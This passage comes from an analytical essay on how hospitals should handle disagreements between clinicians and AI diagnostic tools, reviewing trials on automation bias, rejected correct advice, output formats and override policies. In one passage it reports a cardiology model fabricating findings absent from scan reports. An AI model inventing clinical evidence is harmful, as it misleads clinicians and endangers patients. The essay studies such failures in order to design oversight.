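The junior residents account for much of that result. Professors and senior residents were right in 25 of their 56 rejections, slightly under half, while junior residents were right in 8 of 48. A hospital with figures like these might reasonably let a professor reject the tool's answer without consulting anyone but ask a junior resident to call someone first. Experience didn't keep clinicians from adopting the tool's errors, though. The professors changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones at the highest rate, in 5% of readings, sometimes switching from a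 correct answer of "neither" to a disease after seeing the tool's output. They finished slightly below the senior residents. The test included only three professors, so one unusual reader could have produced much of this pattern.

Only 13 of the 46 lost diagnoses arose from a disagreement with the tool. In the other 33, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the tool's, so the tool can hardly have caused the change. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 losses to ordinary variation in a reader's answers over three months.

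These proportions don't hold even for other image readers. In the skin-lesion experiment by Wies and colleagues, the tool was right in 359 of the 505 disagreements, or 71%, and the clinician was right in the other 29%. Always deferring to the tool would have overruled far more correct judgements there. False confirmation was also more common, as clinicians and the tool were both wrong in 15% of their agreements about skin lesions, compared with only 1% or 2% of the 801 first-reading agreements about eardrums.

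There are several reasons to doubt that a clinic would see the same results as the eardrum test:

- The clinicians saw exactly the same still image as the tool. They had no medical history, couldn't examine the patient and couldn't move the endoscope for a better view, so they lacked most of the extra evidence that might make a clinician right and a tool wrong.
- They spent a median of three seconds on each photograph, and no patient's care depended on the answer.
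- A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the shared opinion of two ear specialists. The researchers left out every photograph on which those two disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.
- The same two specialists labelled the photographs used to train the tool. It had learned to reproduce the judgements that the researchers then used to mark it.
- All the photographs came from one hospital, and the test set had no entirely normal ears, so the results say little about false alarms in healthy patients.
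- Every clinician did the unaided reading first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or memory.

### When the advice is wrong

The eardrum tool was wrong on only five photographs, which gave clinicians few chances to follow bad advice. Other researchers have planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

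More recent trials have used real language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

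Physicians who received the erroneous advice scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their top diagnosis was correct in 76% of cases, compared with 91%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the effect in the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, but nobody in the trial worked without AI. The physicians who received planted errors also did not receive three sound recommendations, and part of the difference may come from losing that help. Some errors may also have had nothing to do with the AI. In the simulated consultations described earlier, doctors in Spain made some of the software's mistakes without seeing its suggestions.

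Even so, the Pakistani trial counts against any policy that relies mainly on training. Its physicians had volunteered for a trial about AI, had probably received more instruction than most hospitals will provide, and were free to ignore the model.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light colour rating for each recommendation, with the ratings supplied by three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9.

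The traffic light was in effect a second opinion from three other AI models, which is much cheaper than one from a colleague and available at night. It may work less well outside a trial, because researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, which gave the other models a good chance of detecting them. If a misleading case leads ChatGPT to make an error on its own, the other models may make the same error, and the light would be green even though the answer was wrong.

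### How the output is presented

How well clinicians catch an error may also depend on how the answer is presented. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output as either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

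| Format | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Rejected a correct diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25–31% | 10–19% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Ranked list of five | 63–80% | 12–25% | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 6–9% | 12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation, as well as its diagnosis, was right. For the ranked list, the table shows how often radiologists followed the first item.

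The ranked list did worst, which counts against the WHO's suggestion that software should rank several options. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five may look complete and so discourage radiologists from considering anything else. Step-by-step reasoning gives radiologists something to check, and they can abandon the answer if a step looks wrong.

This evidence isn't yet strong enough for a policy to specify a format. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always in the same ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. But in another experiment, reported in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, seeing the model's reasoning didn't help physicians who received a biased answer.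 They often kept their original answer or did worse. They also tended to rate the biased answers neutral or poor, so they seem to have sensed that the answers were weak without being able to correct them.

### Correct advice that clinicians reject

Rejecting good AI advice can lead to more wrong diagnoses than following bad advice, though researchers have paid more attention to the second error, known as automation bias. In the eardrum test, clinicians accepted a wrong answer in 16 disagreements and rejected a correct one in 64 to 69. They were quite good at recognising correct answers, but the tool was right so often that even a modest rate of rejection produced more errors. The two errors were more evenly balanced among the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study who saw step-by-step reasoning. On average, each of them followed about one wrong diagnosis and rejected about one correct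 one.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the Spanish simulation, reports that when doctors could see a correct main suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%). When the software hid its correct suggestion, their first diagnosis still matched it in 47 of 73 (64%). Showing a correct suggestion therefore seems to have raised the match rate, but doctors who could see one still gave a different first diagnosis in nearly one consultation in five.

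One reason doctors turn down correct answers from AI seems to be that many want it to confirm what they already think. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 cardiologists and 20 patients in the Netherlands about software that uses routine health records to rule out coronary artery disease. Eight cardiologists expected it to clarify or verify their own analysis. Some said they would rely on it if it confirmed their intuition, and one "would always overrule the system" if they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. Five said they would use it only when uncertain.

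Doctors who consult a tool only when they are unsure will never learn about the cases in which they were confident and wrong. The habit seems efficient because a cardiologist who sees an obviously high-risk patient has little reason to spend time typing details into software.

Drogt and colleagues warn that confirmation bias can be as dangerous as automation bias. Doctors have often treated coronary disease as mainly a male condition, and three of the women interviewed for their study described heart symptoms that doctors had failed to recognise. If a tool correctly flags a woman whose symptoms don't fit the usual picture, a cardiologist who trusts it only when it matches their intuition will dismiss it in the kind of case where it could help most. But the interviews, held in 2020 and 2021, were about a tool the cardiologists had not yet used, so they record only what doctors expected to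 do.

For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four complex sepsis patients. For three of the patients, each physician had AI output, such as a predicted risk, a summary of what other clinicians had done for similar patients, or a recommended treatment.

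When the physicians agreed with the AI, it was most often because its output matched a plan they already had. Rejection was "extremely common", and physicians rarely accepted output that contradicted their own assessment. They did so only after something surprising in the output started them on a new line of thought. In the eardrum test, by contrast, clinicians deferred to the AI in 79% of disagreements. Sepsis treatment has fewer clear right answers, and a physician who has just reasoned through a complex patient's case has more invested in a plan than someone who looked at a photograph for three seconds three months earlier.

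Some of these rejections may have been right. The study had no correct answers to compare them with, and the AI drew on the records of similar past patients. Several physicians objected when it indicated that two patients would do best without fluids or drugs to raise their blood pressure. Past patients who went without these treatments may have done better because they were less ill to begin with, in which case the physicians were right to object.

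The AI still influenced what physicians considered and decided. For one patient, 12 of the 19 physicians whose screens mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) considered giving them, and nine did. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. In four cases, physicians dropped a plan after seeing that few other clinicians had chosen it. A log that recorded only whether physicians accepted or rejected a recommendation would miss most of this influence.

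Timing may matter too. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they arrived before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. If that holds for current tools, recording a first judgement before seeing the AI's answer may make clinicians more likely to reject a correct one.

### Clinician alone, AI alone and both together

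A common justification for giving clinicians the final say is that a clinician and an AI tool together will do better than either alone. An early test by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, did not support this. Half of the 50 physicians had access to a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

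Later studies have mostly found that AI helps clinicians, but they offer little evidence that clinicians improve on the AI. In the eardrum test, the combination reached 90% and the tool alone 95%. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, including those who used it. In the Spanish simulation, doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without. Doctors with AI and the software alone performed about equally well, though the study was too small to rule out a substantial difference either way. (One of its three authors gives the company that makes the software as his affiliation.)

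A clinician with AI does better than the AI alone only if, in cases where the two initially disagree, the clinician rejects more wrong answers than right ones. In the eardrum test, clinicians corrected 33 of the tool's wrong diagnoses but rejected 64 to 69 correct ones, so they did worse with the tool than the tool did alone.

Results also vary within the same study. In the Spanish simulation, AI assistance raised accuracy by an estimated 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. The researchers ranked the cases by how well unassisted doctors had done on them, which tends to exaggerate this kind of pattern, but it seems plausible that an extra suggestion is mostly a distraction when the answer is obvious. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* compares physicians with three versions of ChatGPT on written cases. The physicians diagnosed 92% correctly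 and the models 97% to 99%. On choosing the first diagnostic test, the physicians scored 88% and the models 80% to 89%. None of these differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, these figures don't support trusting a model's choice of tests because of its score on diagnoses.

Written cases also favour the AI because somebody has already examined the patient, asked the useful questions and written down the relevant answers. In a real consultation, the clinician does that work, and the AI can only use what the clinician finds. Even the "AI alone" in the Spanish simulation depended on doctors, because the software listened to their conversations with simulated patients.

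Two trials come closer to practice. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists who worked with a model called AMIE made fewer errors overall. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, such as a heart abnormality that the scan report never mentioned. The researchers found that the cardiologists caught most of the fabrications, but the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it probably leaves out any they missed. AMIE corrected itself when the cardiologists questioned a fabrication, although a model that readily changes its answers when questioned may also abandon a correct one.

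*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients, in which researchers compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who didn't. They found no detectable difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans, and took this as evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content. This is somewhat reassuring about automation bias, but one would expect the same result if doctors were ignoring the chatbot's good suggestions along with its bad ones.

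Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have long outperformed. A more accurate model will usually be right in a larger share of disagreements, so clinicians will need better reasons to override it. Its remaining errors may also be harder to spot. A policy based on a study of an older model would not reflect either change.

### Figures for each tool

Whether the clinician or the tool is more often right in a disagreement depends on the tool, the task, who is using the tool, and whether the clinician has evidence that the tool lacks. A policy therefore can't safely assume that either is usually right. A hospital needs its own figures on disagreements for each tool, and a vendor's overall accuracy figure is a poor substitute.

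The most useful count is how often the clinician, the tool or neither was right when they disagreed, with separate totals for different groups of staff. To get it, the hospital needs clinicians' first judgements and a later way to establish the truth, such as a biopsy, a follow-up scan or a review by specialists who don't know which answer came from the tool. It could collect these during a trial period in which the software runs with its output hidden, as it did for some of the Spanish consultations. The hospital would need a second period with the output visible to learn how often clinicians defer to the tool and whether the answers they reject are wrong.

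Small numbers of disagreements will make it hard to estimate how often the tool is right. If it was right in 70 of 100 disagreements, its true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 78%. If it was right in 14 of 20, the range is 48% to 85%, which is too wide for a hospital to decide whether to favour the tool or the clinician. A small hospital may have to pool its figures with those of similar hospitals that use the same version of the tool, or start from another hospital's results and treat them as provisional.

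Counts of who was right should also be weighted by the harm each kind of mistake does. By a simple tally, radiologists in the German screening programme who sent examinations to a conference despite the software's "normal" tag were wrong more than 99% of the time. But a needless conference takes a few minutes of several radiologists' time and sometimes leads to an anxious recall for the woman, while a missed cancer can kill her. A hospital could reasonably let staff override a tool to investigate further, even when they are nearly always wrong, and require much stronger grounds for dismissing an alert.

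## Choosing who decides when they disagree

Ethicists have mostly argued for deference to the tool, clinician override or a second-opinion rule. Each has a serious argument behind it, but each gives poor results in some cases. Letting staff override a tool freely to investigate further, but not to dismiss an alert, is more complicated than any of these rules.

### Deference

The argument for deference is that patients do better, on average, when clinicians follow whichever source is right more often. Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision-making*, hold that a doctor who faces a superior AI system should, as far as the evidence goes, align her verdict with the system's. They are uncomfortable with this result because, as Pozzi and colleagues explain, they think such a doctor will end up violating basic principles of patient-centred medicine. They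 also accept that clinical know-how can excuse a doctor for departing from the system, but she has to justify doing so.

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, make a milder case. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't see how the algorithm reached its answer, so she can't easily tell how much weight to give it. Grote and Berens suggest that deferring is reasonable because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts, so the dermatologist is roughly in the position of one doctor outvoted by a panel. But those experts never examined this patient, and an algorithm trained on their opinions also learns any mistakes they share.

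Since then, the evidence on accuracy has shifted in favour of deferring to AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports of language models outperforming physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests economically and managing chronic conditions such as diabetes. According to research covered in Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), doctors who disagree with AI could also be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, which may give them a selfish reason to defer.

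Some of the debate has moved from whether clinicians should defer to AI to whether AI should act autonomously. Zeke Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and Vinod and Neal Khosla wrote a JAMA article on autonomous AI and the future role of physicians. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees with them that AI will eventually turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the patient's problem, a task many doctors expected to remain human. But he thinks their argument is too optimistic about technology and undervalues what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. He expects that patients will probably still want those things.

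Pozzi and colleagues raise two main objections to deference. One is that researchers often inflate claims about the accuracy of medical AI, though this objection is somewhat weaker now that models have improved. The other is that a treatment decision also depends on which risks are worth taking, which a diagnosis can't settle however accurate it is. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) note that ethical dilemmas often sharply divide reasonable physicians, but that researchers had not systematically examined the values that language models bring to medical advice. They built a set of clinician-verified dilemmas to do so. A doctor who defers to a model on treatment accepts the priorities in its advice as well as the facts, probably without knowing what those priorities are.

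### Clinician override

The WHO and the AMA want clinicians to be able to override AI, and the EU's AI Act will require the products it covers to allow this. The best current argument for this holds even if clinicians are no more accurate than AI. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that somebody must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome, and that AI cannot do these things however accurate it becomes.

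*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* reaches a similar position from the ethicist Edmund Pellegrino's account of moral agency, which requires an agent to understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. AI systems do none of these, so a clinician's accountability can't pass to them. Pozzi and colleagues trace a related idea, "meaningful human control", to the debate about automated weapons, where it meant that human operators should keep control of important decisions and so remain morally responsible for them.

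Accountability is a good reason to give the clinician the decision, but not to prefer her first opinion to the tool's, because she is just as accountable if she changes her mind and follows the tool. Override rules also tend to let clinicians overrule a tool when necessary, without specifying when that is. As Pozzi and colleagues point out, this lets a clinician who simply dislikes algorithms discard the output of a reliable one.

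Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger of overruling a correct system with a 2015 rollercoaster accident at Alton Towers, an English theme park. A human overruled the ride's computerised safety system, and the accident seriously injured five people. Pozzi and colleagues found little documentation of similar incidents with medical AI and consider the subject under-researched. Such incidents may be hard to recognise because the harm from ignoring a correct output can look like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

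### A second human opinion

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" under which another physician must give a second opinion if a diagnostic AI contradicts the first diagnosis of the physician in charge. They argue that two doctors, unlike a doctor and an AI system, can explain their reasons to each other, learn from the exchange and share responsibility for the result. Language models now produce reasons on request, which weakens the first part of this argument, but they still can't share responsibility.

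Some patients make the same distinction. *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, an interview study, quotes a patient who thought that AI output, like a heart monitor reading or a blood test, was not a second opinion. Other patients in the study disagreed. Clinicians are also divided. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some clinicians who check for melanoma compared AI with a more expert colleague, others with a peer or a "less expert colleague".

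A second-opinion rule creates more work the more often the tool and the clinician disagree. In the German screening programme, the software contradicted a finding of normal in under 1% of examinations, so a colleague could review every disagreement. In the eardrum test, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the tool's in 38% of readings, and few clinics could consult a colleague that often.

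Kempt and Nagel's rule closes a case once doctor and tool agree. Jongsma and Sand replied that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. In the skin-lesion experiment, a rule that required a second opinion only when doctor and tool disagreed would have missed 29% of the clinicians' unaided errors, because the tool was wrong in those readings too.

But agreements don't need as many second opinions as disagreements. In the same experiment, the clinician was wrong in 71% of disagreements and 15% of agreements, so a colleague's review would help much more in the disagreements. Pozzi and colleagues argue that treating the two differently is unwarranted without prior knowledge of who is right, but a hospital that has counted the errors on each side has that knowledge. It can still apply Jongsma and Sand's point in a more limited way. If it already requires two people to approve a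 decision, an AI tool's agreement should not replace one of them.

### The lung clot case

Pozzi and colleagues apply all three rules to their hypothetical patient, a 75-year-old with a small lung clot, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding. The patient has come to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. Untreated lung clots can kill up to 30% of patients, but clots this small may not always need treatment, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

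The fictional tool, PE-TER, has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as clinicians. It recommends full-dose blood thinners, but Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

If Dr Parker defers, she relies on a comparison with similar patients who did best on the full dose and sets aside what she has learned from seeing and talking to the patient. She must also justify the treatment to the patient without being able to reconstruct all the reasons for it.

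If she overrides PE-TER and keeps to her plan, she may miss a useful prompt to ask whether withholding treatment is really best. Calling a colleague could delay treatment, which works for a lung clot only if it starts promptly, and the colleague might prefer yet another option, such as a clot-dissolving drug. The two doctors could explain their reasons to each other and still disagree with the tool.

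Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might instead choose a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. She would then be considering PE-TER's recommendation without following it.

Pozzi and colleagues also argue, more generally, that neither the clinician nor the tool should have the status of an authority. They take from the philosopher Arnon Keren the view that an authority's word gives us a reason to disregard other evidence we may have. They would instead treat the tool's output as one more piece of evidence, which might lead a doctor to repeat a test, revise the suspected stage of a disease, change a dose or refer the patient to a different specialist.

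In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma ask which disagreements need resolving, since some may be harmless or even productive. They conclude that a standard protocol for every type of disagreement is undesirable, but they leave open the criteria for telling which do need resolving.

### Whether the argument rules out a policy

Defenders of clinician override can easily reply that their rule already allows the short course. The WHO's and the AMA's wording doesn't oblige a doctor who departs from an AI output to keep to her original plan. Pozzi and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they accept that some accounts of human control don't require overriding a system at every disagreement. Their argument therefore refutes a rule that the clinician's first plan must stand, but few people defend that rule. The more common rule is that the clinician decides,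 and their argument shows only that this rule doesn't help Dr Parker decide.

Kempt and Nagel could answer that they wrote their rule for diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues extend it to a treatment decision with little time and a convenient option halfway between the two plans. Many disagreements, such as whether a radiologist should call a woman back for tests, have no middle option.

The short course needs more justification than it gets. If the clot needed no treatment, the patient risks bleeding for nothing, and if it needed the full dose, a short course may be too little. A compromise can be worse than either original plan. Anyone, including Dr Parker, would also struggle to tell whether she had learned something from PE-TER's output or merely drifted towards it.

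Still, the main conclusion holds in a narrower form. Pozzi and colleagues reject a single protocol for "all occasions of all types of disagreement" and accept that deferring, overriding and asking a colleague can each be right in some situations. Their view still allows a policy to set a procedure for who decides, what they must check first and when they need to consult a colleague. Without a procedure, a tired doctor on a night shift has to make all these choices alone, and will probably seek help when it is convenient rather than when the patient most needs it.

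The policy needs a way to sort disagreements. Sorting them by how much harm a mistake would do and how long clinicians have to decide is more practical than sorting them by source, because clinicians can usually judge harm and time in the moment but often can't identify the source.

### Tools that inform without recommending

A hospital can avoid some disagreements by choosing tools that don't recommend anything. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, propose this in a white paper from a UK project called Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation). The project compared six ways of arranging a consultation:

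- The clinician works without AI.
- The tool gives a recommendation, which the clinician accepts or replaces. The researchers regard this as the most common arrangement today.
- The tool gives information, such as the patient's risk figures, and no recommendation.
- The tool gives both.
- The tool talks with the patient and agrees a plan, which the clinician either signs off or rejects in favour of an ordinary consultation.
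- The tool talks with the patient, and the clinician then sees that conversation and a recommendation before talking with the patient too.

Twenty-one doctors working in diabetes or obstetrics each held mock consultations, most with actors, about whether to start insulin or advise a caesarean. The researchers wrote the tool's outputs in advance. In each specialty, one output agreed with clinical guidance, one conflicted with it, and one oversimplified an ambiguous case. More than two dozen other clinicians then reviewed transcripts.

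The doctors generally preferred information alone. They liked having risk figures to hand, and several disliked a yes-or-no answer to a complicated question. Disagreement with the tool unsettled them more than surveys suggest. Lawton and colleagues cite an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors in which 54% felt confident about ignoring AI recommendations they disagreed with. In the simulations, one obstetrics doctor said of a recommendation that conflicted with clinical guidance, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot."

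Lawton and colleagues use the term "algorithmic deference" for when a clinician follows an output they believe is worse for the patient, perhaps to protect themselves against liability. They distinguish this from automation bias. As an example of the pressure to defer, they quote a diabetes doctor who felt pushed towards starting insulin and would otherwise have continued with changes to diet and exercise. But by the project's own description, the tool's recommendation in that scenario agreed with clinical guidance, so the pressure may have been moving the doctor towards better care.

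The white paper makes seven recommendations, three of them about the tool's role. It says that tools should provide information but not recommendations, and that this restriction should last until product liability law changes, because Lawton and colleagues expect that clinicians will be blamed for a tool's mistakes under current law. It also says that nobody should treat a tool as a senior colleague, so hospitals should tell staff that they are not expected to defer to it. The other four recommendations cover training by AI companies, disclosure to patients, involving clinicians in design and the amount of information a tool displays.

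The study is good evidence of what doctors want, but much weaker evidence of what would help patients. The reviewers agreed with the outcome 73% of the time, but Lawton and colleagues don't compare the quality of decisions under the six arrangements. The recommendations also give a lot of weight to clinicians' exposure to liability, and the project's funder, the MPS Foundation, was set up by the Medical Protection Society, which defends clinicians in legal disputes.

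Some tools can't avoid making recommendations. Software that marks part of a mammogram as suspicious is in effect recommending another look. Lawton and colleagues also warn that a diagnostic tool becomes a recommender in practice if a hospital protocol dictates treatment based on its output. Clinicians can still treat a recommendation as information about the patient, and for diagnosis it is possible to work out how much that information should change their view.

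### How far an AI result should move the clinician

A hypothetical tool has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its errors are independent of the clinician's. A flag is 18 times as likely in someone who has the disease as in someone who doesn't (90% against 5%), so it should multiply the clinician's estimated odds of disease by 18.

Suppose 2% of patients whose scans a clinician reads as negative turn out to have the disease, so the odds of disease are 2 to 98. If the AI flags the scan, the odds rise to 36 to 98, a probability of 27%. A negative AI result is 9.5 times as likely in someone without the disease as in someone with it (95% against 10%), so it divides the odds by 9.5.

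| Chance of disease before the AI result | AI result | Chance of disease afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (clinician's reading negative) | Flag | 27% |
| 0.2% (clinician's reading negative) | Flag | 3.5% |
| 60% (clinician suspects disease) | Negative | 14% |

Knowing which side is more likely to be right is not enough to decide what to do. In the first row, the clinician is still probably right, but few doctors would want to send home a patient with a 27% chance of serious disease. In the third row, the tool is probably right, but a 14% chance may justify a test.

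The decision depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing the disease does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary test, then testing is worthwhile once the chance of disease passes 5%. By that standard, the first and third patients should have the test and the second should not. An unnecessary second look at the scan does much less harm than an unnecessary test, so a second look could be worthwhile even at 3.5%.

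The 0.2% figure is realistic for screening. If 60 women in 10,000 have breast cancer and a radiologist finds 40 of them, the other 20 are among nearly 10,000 women with a normal reading.

Clinicians' and AI tools' errors are rarely independent. For example, a faint tumour is hard for both a radiologist and software to see. Suppose the tool finds 90% of disease overall but only half of the disease that this clinician misses. A flag after a negative reading then raises the chance of disease from 2% to 17%, rather than to the 27% expected if errors were independent.

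Shared false alarms have the opposite effect. If the harmless features that trigger the tool also tend to mislead the clinician, the tool will rarely flag healthy patients whom the clinician has correctly cleared. If it flags 2% of them instead of 5%, and still finds only half of the missed disease, a cleared patient whom it flags has a 34% chance of having the disease.

To judge which of these is closer to the truth, the hospital needs to know how often a flag is correct among patients its own clinicians have read as negative. A vendor's sensitivity and specificity can't show this. In the German programme, at least 9% of such flags were correct.

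The calculation also assumes that the clinician formed a view before seeing the output. Otherwise the clinician's estimate may already reflect the tool's answer, and updating on that answer counts it twice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour's team in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw systematically biased AI predictions, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to help.

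### A graded scheme

An extra check on a disagreement is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the time and delay it adds. The check can prevent more harm when a wrong decision would be serious and hard to reverse. The delay matters more when the patient can't safely wait. The check is more likely to find a mistake by the clinician when the tool has a good local record in disagreements and the clinician has no evidence that the tool lacked.

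| Requirement | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides alone | A mistake would do little harm, or staff could correct it in time | Dismissing a routine drug warning, or ordering a low-risk scan that the tool doesn't call for |
| Clinician decides after a recheck | A mistake could do serious harm, but the clinician has evidence the tool lacked, the tool has a poor local record, staff could still reverse the decision, or the patient can't wait | Dr Parker's choice of treatment for the lung clot |
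| Second human opinion required | A mistake could do serious harm that is hard to reverse, the patient can wait, and the clinician has no such evidence | Dismissing a cancer alert and sending the patient home |

A recheck means returning to the patient, image or data with the AI's output in view and looking for what could explain the disagreement. It should also confirm that the evidence the tool cites exists. Bihorac recounts that in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, one of the planted errors attributed a woman's muscle weakness to the wrong disease, citing an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that the physicians had never received.

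Clinicians could avoid second opinions by claiming to have information that the tool lacks. The policy should therefore require them to cite a specific fact, such as the patient's earlier reaction to a drug or a finding from the physical examination. Some clinicians will object that this undervalues experience, and Pozzi and colleagues regard a trained "gut feeling" as valuable knowledge. A reasonable compromise is to let a gut feeling justify further investigation but not the dismissal of a serious alert.

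Rechecking first keeps the number of second opinions manageable. In the eardrum test, clinicians rejected the tool's answer in only 8% of their final diagnoses. About two-thirds of those diagnoses were wrong, so a colleague could have caught many mistakes. In the German programme, radiologists rejected about four alerts for every 1,000 women screened.

Clinicians sometimes also need a second opinion when they defer to an AI tool. A surgeon who first judged an operation unnecessary and then changes her mind because of a tool may be right or wrong to do so. If the operation can't be undone and the patient can wait, a colleague should give an opinion first.

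The second clinician should assess the case before hearing what the first clinician or the tool concluded, or the second opinion won't be independent. The two clinicians may still disagree, as Pozzi and colleagues warn. The simplest solution is for the treating clinician to decide after hearing the second clinician's opinion. For some tools, a hospital may prefer a fixed tie-break, such as the conference of radiologists used in the German programme.

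A colleague can't settle a disagreement about values, where the patient's own preference should carry the most weight.

None of the three levels requires a clinician to follow the tool. Clinicians in the eardrum test would have done better by always deferring, but a tool's record is based on past patients, and a software update or a change in who comes to the hospital can make it misleading. A second opinion gives patients some of the benefit of an accurate tool and keeps a person answerable for the decision. New tools have no local record, so a hospital should apply the stricter level to serious decisions until it has counted enough disagreements. It can also set stricter levels for junior staff if their overrides are wrong more often.

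*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* also considers the stakes of a decision, but uses them to set how much the AI may do. It limits AI to a low-agency advisory role in safety-critical or value-laden decisions and allows it more freedom elsewhere, for example to initiate alerts. Hospitals will have to decide how much freedom to give tools that carry out actions themselves.

### Tools that act unless someone stops them

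The graded scheme assumes that a clinician makes a decision. But when a tool acts unless someone stops it, its plan goes ahead even if the clinician is busy, asleep or unaware of it. A policy that allows this in effect makes deference to the tool the default. The palliative care trial showed that such a default can greatly change the care patients receive.

Doctors may resist such defaults when they have time to think. In the Shared CAIRE arrangement where a tool had already agreed a plan with the patient, every clinician chose to see the patient instead of signing off the plan. But they were in a research study with one case in front of them, and a doctor with 60 plans to approve in one morning may behave differently.

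The hospital should decide which actions a tool may take before switching it on. A summary of American College of Physicians ethics guidance by epocrates, a clinical reference service, says that autonomous AI should be rare and confined to low-risk, low-complexity decisions, and that it should always allow a clinician to be brought in. The hospital should also consider whether an action can be undone. A tool can book a follow-up appointment without approval because a clinician can cancel it later, but a tool that changes an insulin dose may harm the patient before anyone reviews the change.

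A hospital should delay each action it permits the tool to take long enough for a responsible clinician to see it, and a named person should be on duty to do so. If nobody is available, the tool should hold the action. Any clinician involved in the patient's care should be able to stop the action at once, without giving a reason or finding a colleague. The hospital must also say what happens to the patient after a stop, since interrupting treatment can be dangerous too.

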